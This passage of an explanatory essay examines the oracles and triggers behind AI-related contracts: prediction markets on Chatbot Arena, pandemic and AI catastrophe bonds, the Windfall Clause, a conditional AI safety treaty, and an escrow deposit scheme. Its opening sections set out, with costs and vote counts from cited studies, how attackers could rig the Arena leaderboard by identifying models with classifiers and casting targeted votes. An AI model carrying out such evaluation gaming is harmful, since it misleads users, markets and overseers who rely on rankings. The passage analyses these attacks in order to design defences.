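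A trader, or a developer that wants the publicity, could also change the leaderboard itself. Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that model A beats model B with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*B − *r*A) / 400))

where *r*A and *r*B are their scores. A model that leads by 10 points should win only 51.4% of the votes between the two, so it may not take many false votes to reverse the order.

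Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this gives little protection. They collected many answers to the same prompt from different models and trained a simple classifier on the words each model used. The classifier could usually identify a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. A developer could identify its own model even more reliably by logging everything the model writes and searching the log for Arena's answers.

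The researchers then simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker asked questions until the chosen model came up, then voted for it. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to ask about 45,000 questions to cast them. Without defences, training the classifier would account for nearly all the cost, at about $440.

Arena already blocked bots and discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name, and it was adding logins and other checks. It told the researchers that it knew of no real attempt to rig the leaderboard. The cost of an attack on a defended site is roughly

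accounts × cost per account + questions × cost per question + classifier

If Arena refused to count repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new prompt and a new classifier for each question. This would cost about $2.20 a question, or $99,000 for 45,000 questions. A trader might still make a profit if enough people would take the other side of a large bet.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting in comparisons that don't include it. This makes rigging much easier, because the model appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Arena fits all the scores together, so every vote affects every model to some extent. When the model ranked just above the attacker's faces a weaker one, a vote for the weaker one lowers the competitor's score. In the researchers' simulation, a small Microsoft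 model rose one place over about 27,000 honest new votes and 15 places when they rigged the votes this way. In some cases, a few hundred rigged votes improved a model's rank.

The most recent study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), also found ways to raise a model's rank without dishonest votes. It used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. One method was to ask questions only in areas where the chosen model does well. One model rose from 33rd place to 18th when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, and all of those votes could be sincere. Another method was to enter copies of a different model that the chosen one usually beats and its competitors often lose to. Each method raised a model by up to 15 places, and together they raised it by up to 45.

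Those figures overstate the danger to a market that pays out on which model ranks first. Models near the top were harder to move, and the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues could move some models two or three places with under 2% of the votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000 votes.

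An attacker needs to hold first place only at the time of the check. Kalshi's contract terms for these markets, *TOPMODEL*, exclude revisions to the leaderboard after the contract expires. If Arena discovered the false votes on 2 January and removed them, the payout would stand. Something similar happened at Mango Markets, where the oracle accurately reported a price that one trader had manipulated.

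Huang and colleagues suggest that Arena publish slightly altered scores, because attackers who copy the public ranking to look like ordinary voters would also copy the errors and expose themselves. But a contract that settled on the altered scores could pay the wrong people. Fleisig and colleagues tested another defence, a formula that gives less weight to wins by weak models. It cut the largest gain from entering copies of a model from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

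### Pandemic bonds and basis risk

Ordinary insurance pays after someone proves a loss, which can take years. Index insurance pays when an agreed measurement reaches a set level, as with the Kenyan farmers' rainfall. It is faster, but the measurement may not match the actual harm. Insurers call this basis risk, and the World Bank's pandemic bonds are a well-known example.

The World Bank sold $320 million of these bonds in 2017, and related contracts brought the total cover to $425 million. Investors received high interest, about 11 percentage points above a benchmark rate on the riskier class. If an outbreak met the bonds' conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries to fight the disease. An outside modelling company, AIR Worldwide, used official counts of cases and deaths to check whether the conditions had been met.

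An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people over two years, but the bonds paid nothing. They covered Ebola only if it killed at least 20 people in a second country, and only a handful died in Uganda. The condition made sense as a sign of international spread, but it also meant that Congo could get less help from the bonds when its neighbours were better at stopping the disease.

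COVID-19 was slow to meet the conditions for a payout, which required twelve weeks to pass from the start of the outbreak and cases to be growing fast enough in developing countries. The bonds and related contracts paid $195.84 million in April 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world. The money was shared among 64 countries, or about $3 million each. The World Bank did not issue a second set of bonds.

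The bonds failed Congo because the contract gave the most weight to where deaths occurred. The index recorded the deaths, so better counts wouldn't have helped, and the failure didn't require anyone to cheat.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil have proposed that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds. Investors would earn interest but lose their money if an AI disaster occurred. The money would sit in a separate account from the start, so victims could still collect if the disaster bankrupted the developer.

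The bond needs a trigger, and the obvious options require different oracles. If it pays when losses pass, say, $10 billion, insurers can add up the losses, but somebody has to establish that AI caused them. After a cyberattack, that could take years of argument. A bond that pays when a model reaches a capability threshold doesn't require proof of causation and could fund vaccines or software repairs before anyone is hurt. But its oracle is an evaluator, who faces all the difficulties of measuring capability, and the bond could pay out even if the model never harms anyone.

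Basis risk is especially severe for rare events. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year, and a bond pays out in 70% of catastrophes and, by mistake, in 1% of years without one. In any year, the chance of a correct payout is 0.7% and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.99%, so about 59% of payouts would be mistaken.

Supporters can reasonably hope that the public would learn from the bonds' price how dangerous investors think AI is. If investors demanded an extra 5% a year to hold a bond that would lose everything when triggered, they would presumably put the annual chance of a trigger at no more than about 5%. However, the price would reflect the trigger, including its mistakes, rather than the danger itself. It would also include a reward for bearing risk, and investors have no reason to price a disaster that would leave nobody to pay.

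The payout should go to victims or a public fund. If it went to the developer, the developer would profit from a high capability score, and investors would have reason to insist on a weak test.

### Deposits, programs and treaties

Other proposals would bind developers or states more directly. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a developer promises to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world economic output. Like the $100 billion test, it relies on financial accounts. It can share the benefits of AI, but it would be little use as a safety trigger because a model can be dangerous before it is profitable.

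Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. States would agree in advance to stop unsafe training if AI came close to escaping human control. As with an if-then commitment, governments that think the danger is remote would expect to have to do little. In a fuller version from 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten use computing power as the first trigger. Training that used more than a set amount would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

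| Proposal | What triggers it | Oracle it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Very large profits | Accountants | Danger may come before profit |
| Deposit in escrow | A broken promise about safeguards | A named evaluator and an appeal panel | Few people may be qualified to judge |
| Smart contract | A signed report | Whoever holds the signing keys | It executes a wrong report as readily as a right one |
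| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Computing power, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Chip records, then a network of safety institutes | States may distrust one another's institutes |

Computing power is easier to verify than capability because it takes large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count. But it has its own basis risk. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that first required the treaty's full limit would need only a ninth of it after two years. The institutes would have to keep lowering the limit and agree each time on what smaller models can do.

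The institutes' second finding is harder because a government that is behind in AI gains if the network pauses the leader, while the leader's government gains if it doesn't. The leader can block a pause that needs a unanimous vote, but may refuse to join if a simple majority is enough. A treaty could let any two institutes from different blocs impose a short pause while others repeat the test, and require a larger majority to extend the pause. Neither side could then veto the first few weeks, when a mistake does the least harm.

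### A deposit, worked through

Suppose a developer promises to release a model only with strong safeguards, unless an evaluator has ruled out a dangerous biological capability. The developer backs the promise with a deposit in escrow, where a third party, such as a bank, holds the money until the contract's terms determine who gets it.

The deposit should be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If breaking the promise would again gain the developer $200 million, but with a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit has to exceed $400 million. A $500 million deposit would cost the developer $20 million a year if tying up the money costs 4% a year after interest. Good inspections also save the developer money, because at the 20% chance of detection in the earlier example, the deposit would have to exceed $1 billion and would cost at least $40 million a year.

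The developer should lose the deposit for releasing the model without the required safeguards or for releasing a different model from the one tested, but not merely because the model turns out to be dangerous. Otherwise an honest test could cost the developer the deposit, and the developer would have a large financial incentive to prefer a weak one.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer pays in $500 million and registers the fingerprint of the model |
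| 1–30 | An evaluator named in the contract tests the model, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| 30 | The evaluator reports that it has ruled the capability out, or that it hasn't |
| 31–44 | The developer or any approved evaluator can challenge the report with a $1 million bond |
| 45–74 | If there is a challenge, a second evaluator repeats the test and a panel of five decides |
| 75 | The finding takes effect, and until then the developer can release the model only with the safeguards |

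Under a safety commitment, the safeguards must stay in place if the evaluator misses its deadline or the panel can't agree. An optimistic oracle, by contrast, accepts a proposed answer if nobody disputes it in time.

Challengers also need a reason to act when they are unsure. Suppose a successful challenger gets its bond back with a $3 million reward, which the developer pays into a separate fund at the start. Leaving aside the cost of checking, a challenge is worthwhile when the chance of success *p* satisfies

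*p* × $3 million > (1 − *p*) × $1 million

or when *p* is above 25%, instead of the 50% needed when the reward only equals the bond. The lower figure brings more mistaken challenges, but missing a dangerous model is much worse than repeating a test.

The hardest case is when the evidence is dangerous. The evaluator's proof might be a transcript in which the model correctly explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Publishing it would do the harm that the contract is meant to prevent. The evaluator could instead publish the transcript's fingerprint and its conclusion, and show the transcript only to the panel, whose members have security clearance and read it in a secure room. The panel would publish how each member voted and as much of its reasoning as is safe. If someone reopened the case years later, the fingerprint would show whether the new panel had the same evidence.

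This rules out an oracle like UMA, whose token holders can't judge a transcript they aren't allowed to read. It also means that, with $500 million at stake, the developer would need to win over only three of the five panel members, and the public couldn't check their work. Choosing the panel by lot from a longer list, after the evaluator has reported, would make the panel harder to influence. Barring members from working for any AI developer for several years afterwards would also help, though it might leave few candidates.

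A smart contract could hold the deposit in place of the bank and pay it out when three of the five members sign, so the developer could not persuade the bank to delay payment. But a court can order a bank to freeze a payment if the evidence turns out to be forged, while a program with no way to freeze payments would pay anyway. The program also cannot put safeguards on a model. It can take the developer's money after a bad release, but customers may already have the model by then.
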